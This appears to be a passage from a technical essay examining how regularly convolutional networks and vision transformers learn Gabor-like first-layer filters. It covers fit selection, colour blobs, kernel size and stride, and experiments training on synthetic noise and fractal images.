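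The close match also creates a problem for the defender, because the Gabor formula can fit filters that are not Gabor-like. If the bump is round, with σ = 2 pixels, and the wavelength is 40 pixels, the weight 3 pixels from the centre is 0.29 across the stripes and 0.32 along them. On a small grid this filter is a nearly round blob, with no useful orientation and no preference for a middle range of frequencies. A good fit to the Gabor formula is therefore not evidence that a filter is oriented or band-pass, so researchers also have to report the fitted parameters.

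The choice of formula affects the grouping, as work on newer networks illustrates. In *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025) studied ConvNeXt, a convolutional network in which one type of layer applies a separate small filter to each channel. Earlier work had sorted millions of these filters into a few classes and found that a network could manage with only eight filters: one Gaussian blob, one sharpening filter, two centred first derivatives and four off-centre first derivatives at very fine scales. Lindeberg and colleagues replaced these eight with idealised Gaussian-based filters and found that a reduced ConvNeXt was almost as accurate on ImageNet as one with filters trained from scratch.

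These filters come from layers after the first, so they don't show what a first layer contains. They do show that a set of recurring filters can include both oriented and unoriented members, and that a researcher who started from the Gaussian would call the whole set one family. Someone who started from the Gabor function might have described the six derivatives as broad-band Gabor filters and treated the other two as exceptions. The study fitted the filters only with Gaussian-based formulas, so it didn't test which description is better.

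### Fits to chosen filters

Reports of how well the Gabor formula fits often cover only the filters it fits best. For example, the preprint of *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs* reports a mean correlation of 92.61 per cent between learned filters and their Gabor fits, although another version of the study gives 0.89.

The network's extra filtering stage was a single filter of 11 by 11 pixels, which the researchers included to imitate the relay between the eye and the cortex. During training, this filter became a round centre-surround spot. The next layer, which the researchers wanted to study, had 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, all either sharply tuned for orientation or more complex in shape. Round, Gaussian-like filters appear in that layer only when the extra stage is missing, so including the stage in effect kept them out.

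They then kept the 48 filters that correlated best with their Gabor fits and set aside the other 16. They noted that some of the learned filters were "neither Gaussian-, nor Gabor-like". If the 16 had an average correlation of, say, 0.6, the mean for the whole layer would be about 0.84 instead of 0.93. The researchers selected filters by rank, not by a minimum quality of fit, so the figure of 48 also doesn't show how many filters fit well.

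The selection was reasonable because they wanted to study how the filters connect to each other. That required a position and an orientation for each filter, and a badly fitted filter has no reliable orientation. They also displayed all of the filters. But it is a mistake to quote the 92.61 per cent as a measure of how Gabor-like first layers are in general.

Similar exclusions are common in models of the visual cortex. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* left out receptive fields that were poorly fitted by a Gabor function, and those whose centre was outside the image patch or too close to its edge. *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* also removed poorly fitted fields before comparing the remaining shapes with those of macaque neurons. In *Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway*, a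 unit counted as a putative simple cell only if its correlation with a fitted Gabor function was above 0.4.

A correlation of 0.4 means that a Gabor function accounts for 16 per cent of the variation in the weights, so the test is lenient. But it still makes the argument partly circular. If a unit must fit a Gabor function to count as a simple cell, we learn little about a model from finding that its simple cells are Gabor-like. The share of units that passed the test would be more informative.

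The defender has two replies. The first is that a bad fit may be the fault of the fitting method. The Gabor formula has seven or eight parameters, and a search for the best values can get stuck on poor ones. *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* describes its search method as "not very reliable", so some of the fields it removed might have fit a Gabor function well.

The second reply is that careful fitting can leave few exceptions. *The development of active binocular vision under normal and alternate rearing conditions*, which simulates how vision with two eyes develops, started each fit from 150 random sets of values. It kept fits with a squared error of at most 0.2, which included more than 96 per cent of the receptive fields in the condition that represented healthy development. This suggests that excluding bad fits may sometimes change little, though it is a single model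 and the result depends on the cut-off. Some recorded V1 neurons, however, fit the formula poorly for reasons that better software would not remove.

### Exceptions that may not reach publication

Selection can also happen before anyone fits a formula. Yosinski and colleagues wrote that researchers suspect a bug whenever a first layer lacks Gabor filters or colour blobs. If so, few exceptions will reach publication.

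Suppose that 100 teams each train a network and 10 of them get a first layer without Gabor-like filters. If eight of the 10 conclude that something is wrong and abandon their networks, readers will see two exceptions among 92 networks, or about 2 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. If the eight teams instead retrain until the filters look right, all 100 networks are published and the rate is again 2 per cent. No team has been dishonest, and each decision may have been sensible.

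The numbers are invented, and the size of the real effect is unknown. Yosinski and colleagues described an attitude but did not count how many networks researchers had discarded. The bias must be incomplete, because InceptionV1 became well known despite its messy first layer.

Selection can't explain why the filters exist, because researchers can only select from the results that training produces, and random weights would almost never form a clean set of edge detectors by chance. Training has to produce Gabor-like filters fairly often for researchers to have come to expect them. The selection argument therefore bears on the claim that *all* networks learn them, not that many do.

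The reason researchers abandon a network also matters. If networks with noisy first layers also classify images badly, a team would reject them on performance alone, and the look of the filters would just be an early warning. The selection would then be evidence that networks that work well tend to have Gabor-like filters. If the networks perform equally well, the preference only reflects what researchers expect filters to look like. Surveys of trained networks can help separate these cases if they include networks that nobody chose for the look of their filters.

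### Colour blobs

Yosinski and colleagues also report that colour blobs appear in first layers as regularly as Gabor filters. A colour blob is a patch that responds positively to one colour and negatively to another, with little or no preference for orientation. Accounts of the recurring first-layer filters usually mention colour blobs briefly or omit them.

Part of the reason is that some systems were trained on images without colour. The classic studies of sparse coding and independent component analysis used brightness alone, and the Lie symmetries study converted its colour photographs to greyscale before training. Colour blobs could not form in these systems, so when researchers compare filters across systems, the edge detectors are the shared part.

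Pérez and colleagues give a more balanced description, reporting blobs as well as oriented edges and bars, both in the original AlexNet's first layer and in their own version with Gabor layers. In their version, each Gabor filter acts on a single colour channel and a later step mixes the channels, so a layer in which every filter is an exact Gabor function can still produce blobs, for the reason given above. This weakens the idea that successfully replacing a first layer with Gabor functions proves the layer was made of edge detectors.

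V1 has a similar mixture of neurons. *Normative theory of visual receptive fields* describes cells in macaques with roughly circular receptive fields that compare red with green, or yellow with blue, between centre and surround. It models them by calculating colour differences, such as (R − G)/2 for red against green, and then applying a round centre-surround filter instead of a Gabor function. However, *A Compound Computational Model for Filling-In Processes Triggered by Edges* cites a large number of studies in which many of the neurons that compare colours across space are also selective for orientation, and it models these neurons with a Gabor function.

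First layers also contain colour blobs, but a defender of the category "Gabor-like" can reply that a category doesn't have to include everything found in the same place. On this view, colour blobs are a second recurring feature, which supporters of universality should welcome. This is a good defence of the category, but it is less helpful for explaining first layers, because an explanation that predicts only oriented filters leaves out a regular part of the layer.

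### Findings that would separate one kind from several

Vague boundaries alone can't settle whether "Gabor-like" covers several different things, because species have them too and Boyd's account of kinds allows for them. Jade is two things because a sample's composition predicts other properties, such as density, that its appearance does not reveal.

In a comparable test for the filters, researchers would fit several formulas to every filter in a large set of networks, chosen without regard to how their filters look. They would judge each formula by how well it predicts weights left out of the fit, so that more flexible formulas don't win automatically. They could then look for gaps in the bandwidths, aspect ratios, phases and colour preferences. A continuous spread from blobs through edges to many-striped filters would favour one varied kind, or a single range that people have divided for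 convenience, while separate clusters would favour several kinds. The gaps would need a separate test, because a clustering program divides any data into as many groups as the user requests.

Even if the filters form clusters, the sceptic also needs the clusters to have different causes, since male and female birds of one species can look quite different. For example, changing the training images might remove one cluster and leave the other untouched, or one might appear in untrained simulations such as Linsker's while the other appears only after training on photographs.

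It would also matter whether each group included both network filters and cortical cells. If so, "Gabor-like" would be a loose name for two kinds, each found in both networks and monkeys. If instead all the network filters fell into one group and all the cortical cells into the other, with different causes, they would resemble each other as jadeite and nephrite do, two different minerals that are both called jade. Inferences from one group to the other would then be unreliable even where the shapes match closely.

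## How regularly do networks learn these filters?

Yosinski and colleagues wrote in 2014 that networks trained on images all tend to learn Gabor filters or colour blobs in their first layer, but they gave no counts. Later measurements largely support this claim for networks of that period, whose first-layer filters are 7 or 11 pixels wide. The evidence is much weaker for newer designs, which use smaller filters or apply them to patches of the image that don't overlap.

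### The first layer of InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Its first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels. For their overview of the network's early layers, Olah and colleagues sorted every unit by hand. In the first layer they found two families, Gabor filters and colour-contrast detectors, and left the other filters uncategorised. The two families contain 85 per cent of the filters, according to *Distill*, an article in the newsletter Dynamically Typed.

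Gabor filters alone must make up less than 85 per cent, and how much less depends partly on the definition. Dynamically Typed describes both families as coming in various orientations. A filter that detects a green-purple boundary at one particular angle is localised and oriented, so some people would call it Gabor-like, while others would count it with the colour blobs.

Sorting units by hand also leaves open whether the families describe anything the layer does. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) tests this. The researchers predicted that the Gabor units would vary in frequency, angle and phase, as a standard bank of Gabor filters does, and that the colour units would cover four contrasts: green with purple, orange with blue, green with red, and blue with red. They ran independent component analysis with 16 components on the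 layer and found every predicted dimension. This supports the two families, although the researchers identified the dimensions by looking at pictures, already knowing what they had predicted. They made no prediction about the uncategorised units, so the test does not explain those.

It is probably normal for a network to learn some first-layer filters that aren't Gabor-like. *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs* calls it reasonable that some first-layer filters took on more complex shapes, because the researchers had imposed no geometric structure on the later layers.

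### Matching units across separately trained networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested whether two networks learn the same individual units. They trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. The copies' accuracies were between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. The researchers recorded every unit's output over the whole validation set, correlated each unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another, and paired each unit with its most correlated counterpart.

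In the first layer, the best pairs of units had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Seventeen per cent of the units, or about 16 of 96, had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. That share was 37 per cent in the second layer, 63 in the third, 92 in the fourth and 75 in the fifth. The first layer is the most reproducible of the five, but even there the networks don't learn identical sets of filters.

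The threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since at that level one unit accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other. But correlation can also miss a real similarity. If two Gabor filters differ only in phase (the position of the wave under its bump), the correlation between their outputs, before the network replaces negative values with zero, is roughly the cosine of the phase difference. It falls below 0.5 once the phases differ by more than a sixth of a cycle, even though both filters are still Gabor-like. The unmatched 17 per cent may therefore include ordinary Gabor filters that fall between those of the other network. The matched units may also include colour blobs, because the method matches units without regard to what they detect.

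Li and colleagues allowed for such cases by predicting each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in the other, with a penalty that kept most of the weights at zero. A filter whose phase is an eighth of a cycle from both a cosine filter and a sine filter correlates at only about 0.71 with either, but a weighted sum of the two reproduces it exactly. In the first layer, predicting each unit took an average of 4.7 units from the other network. The prediction error was 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty, when the sum could use all 96 units. They concluded that small groups of units in different networks cover much the same range of patterns, though the individual units differ.

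The regularity thus seems to lie more in the population of filters than in individual ones. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (2022) likewise compares whole layers, by how their filters together distribute energy. All four networks in the matching experiment shared a design and a set of images, so the experiment shows only that the random starting point matters little.

### First-layer kernels of 3 by 3 pixels

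VGG16 and many later networks begin with filters of 3 by 3 pixels, on which a Gabor function barely fits. The simplest vertical edge detector of that size has weights −1, 0, 1 in each row. It keeps at least half of its peak response over about 2.3 octaves, compared with 1.1 for the 7 by 7 filter worked out earlier. It is also less selective for angle, since stripes of wavelength 4 have to turn by about 49 degrees to halve its response, compared with about 25 degrees for the 7 by 7 filter. A bar detector with −1, 2, −1 in each row isn't band-pass, because it responds most strongly to the finest stripes that the grid can show.

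Training also puts little pressure on the first layer to learn such filters. A 3 by 3 window on a colour image contains 27 numbers, and VGG16's first layer has 64 filters. Almost any 27 of these filters would preserve all the information in the window, so later layers can detect the edges instead.

Later layers can do that work by combining small filters into larger ones. In *On filter design in deep convolutional neural network*, a review of how designers choose filters, Hirani and Abdulla (2024) note that two stacked 3 by 3 layers cover the same area as one 5 by 5 layer, and three cover the same area as one 7 by 7 layer. If the first layer applies −1, 0, 1 along a row and the second applies 1, 0, −1 to the result, the two steps together equal a single filter with weights −1, 0, 2, 0, −1. Halved, these weights are −0.5, 0, 1, 0, −0.5, close to the central row of the 7 by 7 Gabor filter (−0.61,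 0, 1, 0, −0.61).

The calculation works only if the first layer's negative outputs are kept, and VGG16 sets them to zero. A network can still recover the full signal if it has pairs of filters with opposite signs, like those in InceptionV1, because the second layer can subtract one filter's output from the other's.

A 3 by 3 first layer is therefore not evidence for or against the recurrence. The network may detect oriented edges two or three layers in, but displaying the first layer's weights would not show this. The filters' lack of a clear shape may also be why VGG16's first layer had the largest errors in Hadji and Wildes's fits.

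### Patch embeddings

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares that don't overlap, often 16 by 16 pixels, and multiplies each square by its first set of filters to get a list of numbers. This step is called the patch embedding. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows from transformers, begins the same way with squares of 4 by 4 pixels.

*Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) describes the filters in this layer as Gabor-like and so leaves the layer out of its analysis. But it supports that description by citing Krizhevsky and colleagues, who studied AlexNet. AlexNet's first layer uses 11-pixel windows that overlap because they move only four pixels at a time. It is therefore an uncertain guide to a layer of separate 4-pixel squares, whose filters need to be measured directly.

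There is reason to expect a difference, at least in transformers. In the common "Base" size of vision transformer, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour channels contains 768 numbers, and the embedding has 768 filters. The layer can therefore keep all the information in a patch, without representing some patterns at the expense of others.

A second reason is that AlexNet immediately sets each filter's negative outputs to zero, so it matters which pattern each filter detects. A transformer normalises the embedding's outputs and multiplies them by further learned matrices, without first setting negative values to zero. If its filters were replaced by mixtures of the same filters, later matrices could undo the mixing and the network would behave in almost the same way. The same freedom to mix filters is why correlations do not determine a single set of whitening filters.

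This argument has gaps. The normalisation treats the outputs one by one, as do some of the methods that adjust the weights, so training may still favour some mixtures over others. In ConvNeXt the next layer filters each output separately, which makes the individual filters matter more. The argument shows only that transformers lack one of the pressures that could produce clean Gabor-like filters. If they do lack it, a fair comparison between a transformer and AlexNet would test whether their filters jointly cover the same patterns, as Li and colleagues did for pairs of AlexNets.

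### Depthwise kernels

A depthwise filter acts on only one channel (one output of the previous layer), whereas an ordinary filter combines all of them. A separate step then mixes the channels. ConvNeXt and many other efficient networks use depthwise filters after their first layer.

Babaiee and colleagues collected more than a million such filters of 7 by 7 pixels, and as many of 5 by 5, from networks trained on ImageNet. They trained an autoencoder to compress each filter into a single number and rebuild it from that number. By looking at the shapes that different numbers produced, they identified a few recurring patterns:

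- a spot with an opposing surround, with either a positive or a negative centre
- a cross, also in two signs
- an edge detector resembling a first derivative, either horizontal or vertical, in two signs
- a second derivative, the rarest pattern

In ConvNeXt V2, spots were the most common pattern, followed by crosses and then edge detectors. Crosses became more frequent in later layers. The first-derivative shapes are the most similar to Gabor-like filters, but they come in only two orientations. The step that mixes channels could produce the other orientations, because a Gaussian derivative at any angle is a weighted sum of the horizontal and vertical ones. For an angle of 30 degrees, the weights are 0.87 and 0.5.

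The share of 7 by 7 filters that fitted one of the patterns was 97 per cent in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, 95 per cent in ConvNeXt Tiny, 81 per cent in HorNet, 79 per cent in MogaNet and 57 per cent in ConvMixer. One layer of the smallest HorNet contained almost no recognisable filters, and Babaiee and colleagues could not explain why. The test was fairly generous, because it accepted any filter whose cosine dissimilarity from a rebuilt pattern was below 0.3, so the pattern could account for as little as half of the variation in the weights.

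These results support the idea that networks learn a small set of filter types. But they don't show that Gabor-like filters recur more widely, because none of these filters acts on pixels and the most common shapes have no orientation. The ordinary filters that Babaiee and colleagues sampled across the layers of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet showed no visible structure, which is hard to reconcile with Hadji and Wildes's claim that windowed waves fill every convolutional layer.

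### A small network trained on CIFAR-10

Leutenegger (2026) reports a more direct exception in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*. Leutenegger trained four networks with three convolutional layers, each using a different learning rule, and left a fifth untrained. The training set was 8,000 images from CIFAR-10, each 32 by 32 pixels. Backpropagation, the standard rule, calculates how each weight should change to reduce the network's errors. Feedback alignment replaces part of that calculation with fixed random weights. Predictive coding changes weights to reduce errors in the network's predictions of its own activity. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity changes each weight according to which of the two units it connects fires first.

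Leutenegger measured how Gabor-like each first-layer filter was by splitting it into waves and dividing the strength of the strongest wave by the average strength. A filter with equal amounts of every frequency scores 1.

| Learning rule | Test accuracy (per cent) | Spectral score |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 75.0 | 1.99 ± 0.52 |
| Feedback alignment | 38.8 | 1.82 ± 0.36 |
| Spike-timing-dependent plasticity | 57.4 | 1.79 ± 0.47 |
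| Predictive coding | 56.7 | 1.73 ± 0.45 |
| Untrained | 10.0 | 1.73 ± 0.45 |

All the scores are close together. Those for backpropagation and no training differ by 0.26, about half a standard deviation. If the score uses the amplitude of each wave, the 7 by 7 Gabor filter from the worked example would score about 8.7, and even the 3 by 3 edge detector with −1, 0, 1 in each row would score 4.5. So by this measure, a network that classified three quarters of its test images correctly had first-layer filters that looked almost random.

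Leutenegger describes the filters in all five networks as colour-opponent patches and calls this consistent with training on CIFAR-10. However, the untrained filters also fit this description. Random weights for red, green and blue on a small grid look like a patchwork of contrasting colours, so the networks can't have learned the patches from the images. More likely, training hardly changed the filters' appearance.

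The training was also much shorter than AlexNet's. It consisted of 40 passes through 8,000 images, or 320,000 presentations, while AlexNet had over 300 times as many, from about 90 passes through 1.2 million images. In a later revision, Leutenegger withdrew confidence in the study's main result, a comparison with human V1, after finding that it depended on choices in the analysis. That comparison did not use the filter measurements, but the revision did not re-test them. The filter measurements are good evidence that a network can classify small images moderately well without Gabor-like filters, but weak evidence about larger networks.

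### Stride, resolution and training

Kernel size limits the shapes a filter can take, and stride, the number of pixels between one position of the window and the next, limits the frequencies the layer's output can carry. With a stride of s pixels, the limit is 1/(2s) cycles per pixel, which is 0.125 for AlexNet's stride of 4. Stripes with a wavelength of 4 pixels have a frequency of 0.25, above that limit. AlexNet's windows always land on the same part of these stripes, so each filter gives the same output at every position, as it would for an image of uniform brightness. Engineers call this aliasing.

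Hirani and Abdulla report that AlexNet's early filters covered very high and very low frequencies but few in between. When researchers reduced the window from 11 to 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2, the second layer showed fewer aliasing artefacts and the network extracted better features. Because they made both changes, it is hard to say how much the stride contributed.

Image resolution has a less direct effect. If Field's 1/f rule holds, shrinking a photograph leaves its correlations roughly unchanged, so edges should not disappear. But outlines curve more within a fixed number of pixels. If a round object fills half the width of a 224-pixel image, its outline departs from a straight line by about 0.3 pixels over an 11-pixel stretch. In a 32-pixel image, the departure is about 2.2 pixels, so a long, straight filter no longer fits. Over a 3-pixel stretch of that smaller image, the departure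 is only 0.14 pixels. Small images therefore suit filters that are too small to look like Gabor functions.

Training determines whether the filters lose their initial noise. Most networks use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In AlexNet, the shrinkage at the initial learning rate halves a weight about every 14,000 steps, or one and a half passes through the images, unless the training signal keeps renewing it. Random noise therefore fades while useful patterns remain. Weight decay shrinks weights regardless of the filter's angle or frequency, so it can remove noise from a Gabor-like filter but has no obvious way to create one.

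If the training signal is weak, a filter can stay noisy. This may have happened in InceptionV1, which predates batch normalisation and other techniques that make deep networks easier to train.

The starting weights can matter too. Hirani and Abdulla describe an experiment in which filters ended up less noisy when they started from clusters of image data than when they started from random values. Babaiee and colleagues trained two ConvMixers for 50 passes through the data, one starting from random weights and the other from spots, crosses and derivatives. The second had more recognisable filters (96 per cent against 57) and higher accuracy (69.0 per cent against 66.4). Its filters seem to have changed little during training, so the higher share mostly reflects what the researchers put in. They ran the comparison only once.

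### Where the recurrence holds

| Architecture | First-layer kernel or image size | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11 × 11, stride 4 | Gabor-like filters and colour blobs; 83 per cent of units have a counterpart above 0.5 in a second network, as Li and colleagues measured |
| InceptionV1 | 7 × 7, stride 2 | 85 per cent line or colour-contrast detectors, but messy |
| VGG16 | 3 × 3, stride 1 | Too small to show a clear Gabor shape; orientation can develop over several layers |
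| ConvNeXt | 4 × 4, stride 4 | Babaiee and colleagues call the filters Gabor-like but did not measure them |
| Vision transformer | Often 16 × 16, with stride equal to the kernel | Gabor-like filters not established; individual filters are under less pressure to take a particular shape |
| ConvNeXt V2, depthwise layers after the first | 7 × 7 | Mostly spots and crosses, with some horizontal and vertical edge detectors |
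| Leutenegger's three-layer network | Images of 32 × 32 pixels | Colour-opponent patches, close to untrained filters |

There is good evidence that networks regularly learn Gabor-like filters when they train for a long time on large collections of photographs, their first-layer windows overlap and are about 7 pixels wide or more, and a step after each filter discards negative outputs. Such networks should learn varied oriented filters, many colour detectors and a minority of filters that fit neither description. Under other conditions, the first layer can lack visible Gabor-like filters even if the network classifies images well.

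## What happens when the training images change

If photographs cause the filters, a network trained on other images should learn different filters, whereas if convolution causes them, the filters should be much the same whatever the images show. Olshausen and Field's results with artificial images supported the first prediction, but only for sparse coding. Researchers have since tested neural networks in two ways. Some trained small networks on synthetic images whose statistics they could set exactly, which gave clear results about locality but little else. Others trained large networks on noise, fractals or a single picture, but mostly measured how well the networks then classified photographs, which is only indirect evidence about the filters.

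### Synthetic images with and without sharp edges

In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) asked whether a network would learn filters confined to small areas of the image if its design didn't force it to. They used a fully connected network, in which each of 100 hidden units has a separate weight for every pixel of a 28 by 28 image.

They made the images in two steps. First they drew a Gaussian random value z for each pixel, with correlations that fade with distance. Two pixels d apart in a row have correlation exp(−(d/ξ)²), where ξ is the correlation length. Then they turned each value into a brightness

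x = erf(g·z/√2) / Z(g)

Here erf is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, g is the gain, and Z(g) rescales the result to keep the variance at 1. Before rescaling, a gain of 0.1 turns the values 0.5 and 1 into 0.04 and 0.08, so the image stays almost Gaussian and looks blurry. A gain of 10 turns both into 1.00, so nearly every pixel takes one of two brightnesses, with sharp edges between the regions.

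The network had to tell apart two classes of image, with correlation lengths of 2.8 and 5.6 pixels. For pixels four apart in a row, the underlying correlation is 0.13 in the first class and 0.60 in the second. The network was more than 98 per cent accurate. About half of its units became localised, with sizeable weights only in one small region, and detected the class with the longer correlations. The other half learned weights that oscillated rapidly across the whole image, and detected the class with the shorter correlations.

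As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt trained the same network on Gaussian images with the same correlations as the sharpened images. They matched the correlations because the S-shaped function alters them slightly, which might otherwise have explained a difference in the results. The network was nearly as accurate, but none of its units became localised. Each learned a sum of a few waves, much as principal component analysis does.

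To measure localisation, the researchers used the inverse participation ratio:

IPR(w) = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²

For the eight weights (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0), the fourth powers add up to 18 and the squares to 6, so the ratio is 18/6² = 0.5. For the wave (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), it is 8/8² = 0.125. The ratio ranges from 1/n, when all n weights have the same size, to 1, when only one weight differs from zero. It doesn't depend on the order of the weights, so it is also 0.5 for (1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0), where the large weights are scattered. A high ratio therefore doesn't show that the large weights are next to each other, but Ingrosso and Goldt also show the weights themselves. In the Gaussian control, the ratio stayed close to zero throughout training.

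The higher-order statistics took effect late in training. In a smaller network with 400 inputs, the sharpened and Gaussian data gave the same test error until roughly 40,000 updates, when the weights began to localise. Ingrosso and Goldt then simplified the model to one unit and split its learning rule into two terms. One term depends only on correlations, and the other depends on the fourth-order cumulant, the part of the average product of four pixel values that correlations don't account for. This cumulant is zero for Gaussian data. With both terms, the weights became more localised as the gain rose, but with the correlation term alone they stayed spread out at every gain.

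These results are evidence against convolution as the source of locality. In a one-dimensional version of the task, convolutional networks with windows from 9 to 59 pixels wide learned filters much like those of the fully connected network. However, the Gaussian control used a fully connected network, but Hadji and Wildes's claim is about convolutional networks. Training a convolutional network on the Gaussian images would test their claim more directly.

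The window also matters more for photographs than the synthetic results suggest. Ingrosso and Goldt report that fully connected networks do not develop localised filters on their own when trained to classify real images. They suspect that a network needs a great deal of data to learn the higher-order structure. One of their runs used 100,000 images per pixel, or 40 million for a 20 by 20 image, which is over 30 times the size of AlexNet's training set.

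### A learning equation for one unit

Lufkin and colleagues used the same task. Their equation for the weights w of a single unit early in training shows why two-valued pixels favour localised filters most strongly:

(2/τ) dw/dt = φ( Σ₁w / √(w·Σ₁w) ) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

The matrices Σ₀ and Σ₁ hold the covariances of the short- and long-correlation classes, and τ sets the speed of learning. If pixels have variance 1, each entry inside the brackets is the correlation between one pixel and the filter's output in the long-correlation class. The function φ, which Lufkin and colleagues call the amplifier, turns this correlation into a push on the pixel's weight. The last term shrinks the weights and so limits their size. For a correlation a, the amplifier is

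φ(a) = average of X · erf( X·a / √(2(1 − a²)) )

where X is the brightness of a single pixel. The amplifier therefore depends on how the brightness of individual pixels is distributed. The table works it out for three distributions, all with variance 1.

| Pixel values | Excess kurtosis | φ(0.2) | φ(0.8) | φ(0.8) ÷ φ(0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, equally likely | −2 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 5.1 |
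| Gaussian | 0 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 4.0 |
| 0 three times in four, otherwise +2 or −2 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 3.1 |

With Gaussian pixels, a correlation four times as strong pushes a pixel's weight exactly four times as hard, so no region of the filter gains on the others. With two-valued pixels, it pushes about five times as hard, so weights near the strongest part of the filter grow faster than the rest, and the filter shrinks to one place. With heavy-tailed pixels, it pushes less than four times as hard, and the weights stay spread out.

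The equation predicts the early stage of training well but stops being accurate once the weights have localised. In simulations with two-valued pixels, it gave the exact position of the filter's peak for 26 of 28 sets of starting weights, and was far off for the other two. Networks with ten hidden units behaved similarly, although some of their units stayed spread out when the researchers let the second layer learn too.

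### Kurtosis of pixels and kurtosis of responses

This finding need not contradict the case for sparse coding and independent component analysis, in which heavy tails favour localised filters. Lufkin and colleagues' condition concerns the values of single pixels, while the earlier argument concerns the outputs of filters.

Pixel values and edge-filter responses can have excess kurtosis of opposite signs in the same images. Suppose each pixel in a row is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and neighbours differ in one case out of 20. The pixel values have an excess kurtosis of −2. A small edge filter with weights −1 and 1 outputs 0 for 19 out of 20 pairs of neighbours and +2 or −2 for the other, which gives an excess kurtosis of 17. Images made of flat regions with sharp boundaries can therefore have light-tailed pixel values and heavy-tailed edge responses.

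High kurtosis in the responses is also not enough to localise a filter. Lufkin and colleagues proved that when a simple network is trained on elliptical data, under a mild condition on the two classes' correlations, the unit's weights can only settle into a sinusoid. They tested three elliptical distributions, including Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, for which the output of every possible filter has infinite kurtosis. In all three cases, sine curves matched the learned weights with errors between 4 and 10 per cent of the weights' overall size.

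Lufkin and colleagues' networks learned waves from heavy-tailed pixels, but ICA learned localised filters when they gave it pixels with an excess kurtosis of 7.66. They explain that ICA looks for any departure from a Gaussian, whether the tails are heavy or light. The same images can thus produce localised filters with one learning method and waves with another, so an explanation of locality based on image statistics must also specify the learning method.

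It is also uncertain whether the small networks localise for the same reason as AlexNet. In Ingrosso and Goldt's networks, the excess kurtosis of the units' outputs fell below zero as the weights localised. Ricci and colleagues observed the opposite in AlexNet, where the outputs became heavy-tailed as the Gabor-like shapes formed.

Neither study explains why Gabor-like filters are oriented. Lufkin and colleagues describe the localised filter as a bump and note that their units lack simple cells' preferences for orientation and phase.

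### Training on structured noise

Larger networks can learn useful features from computer-generated images. Baradad, Wulff and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise*, trained a version of AlexNet on sets of 105,000 such images. Without labels, the network learned to give similar outputs for two altered crops of the same image and different outputs for crops of different images. The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its outputs to sort photographs into 100 ImageNet categories.

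The synthetic image sets copy different statistics of photographs. One is random noise whose amplitude falls with frequency roughly as it does in photographs. Another also imitates the heavy-tailed responses of oriented wavelet filters. The "dead leaves" images consist of simple shapes dropped at random until they cover the canvas, so they have sharp edges and their power falls with frequency much as it does in photographs. Another set comes from an image generator with random weights, adjusted to produce oriented structure.

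| Training images | Photographs classified correctly (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 21 |
| Noise with a photograph-like spectrum | 31 |
| The same, with photograph-like colours | 37 |
| The same, with wavelet statistics as well | 40 |
| Dead leaves, upright squares | 35 |
| Dead leaves, squares at random angles | 37 |
| Untrained generator with oriented structure | 43 |
| Photographs from the same 100 categories | 63 |

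Training on noise with little more than the right spectrum raised the score 10 points above that of the untrained network, and adding wavelet statistics to spectrum and colour gained only 3. Second-order statistics therefore seem to play a large role. But the score measures how useful the whole network is, so a high score doesn't show that the first layer holds Gabor-like filters. The features Baradad and colleagues display come from the third and fifth layers, and they found that these features do not resemble noise.

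The network trained on upright squares learned features that respond only to horizontal and vertical structure. If the network's design determined the preferred angles, training on upright squares should not have restricted them. This observation concerns deeper layers and rests on visual inspection, but it is the kind of effect that the image-statistics view predicts.

### Training on fractals

*Pre-training without Natural Images* (Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues, 2021) examined the first layer of a network trained on fractals. The researchers defined each category of image by a handful of random transformations, each of which can rotate, stretch and shift the plane. To make an image, a program starts from one point, repeatedly applies a randomly chosen transformation from the set, and draws a dot or small patch on a black background at each new position. Thousands of dots build up a shape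 that repeats itself at several scales and may look like a fern or a leaf. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, to recognise which set of transformations had produced an image.

Kataoka and colleagues displayed the first-layer filters of a network trained on fractals next to those of networks trained on ImageNet and on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes. In their words, the fractal filters were obviously different from those learned from photographs. This is direct evidence against the claim that a convolutional network learns the same filters whatever the images contain. The evidence is incomplete, because they compared the filters by eye and did not measure how localised, oriented or band-pass the filters were. The fractal filters could be a different mixture of Gabor functions, or not Gabor-like at all.

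The filters learned from fractal images were still fairly useful for photographs. Kataoka and colleagues retrained the network on ordinary image sets, either adjusting every layer or keeping some fixed, and measured the percentage of correct answers.

| Layers kept from fractal training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 100 categories | Places, 30 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None fixed | 93.4 | 75.7 | 82.7 | 75.9 |
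| First layer fixed | 92.3 | 72.2 | 77.9 | 74.3 |
| All convolutional layers fixed | 49.4 | 24.7 | 21.2 | 31.4 |

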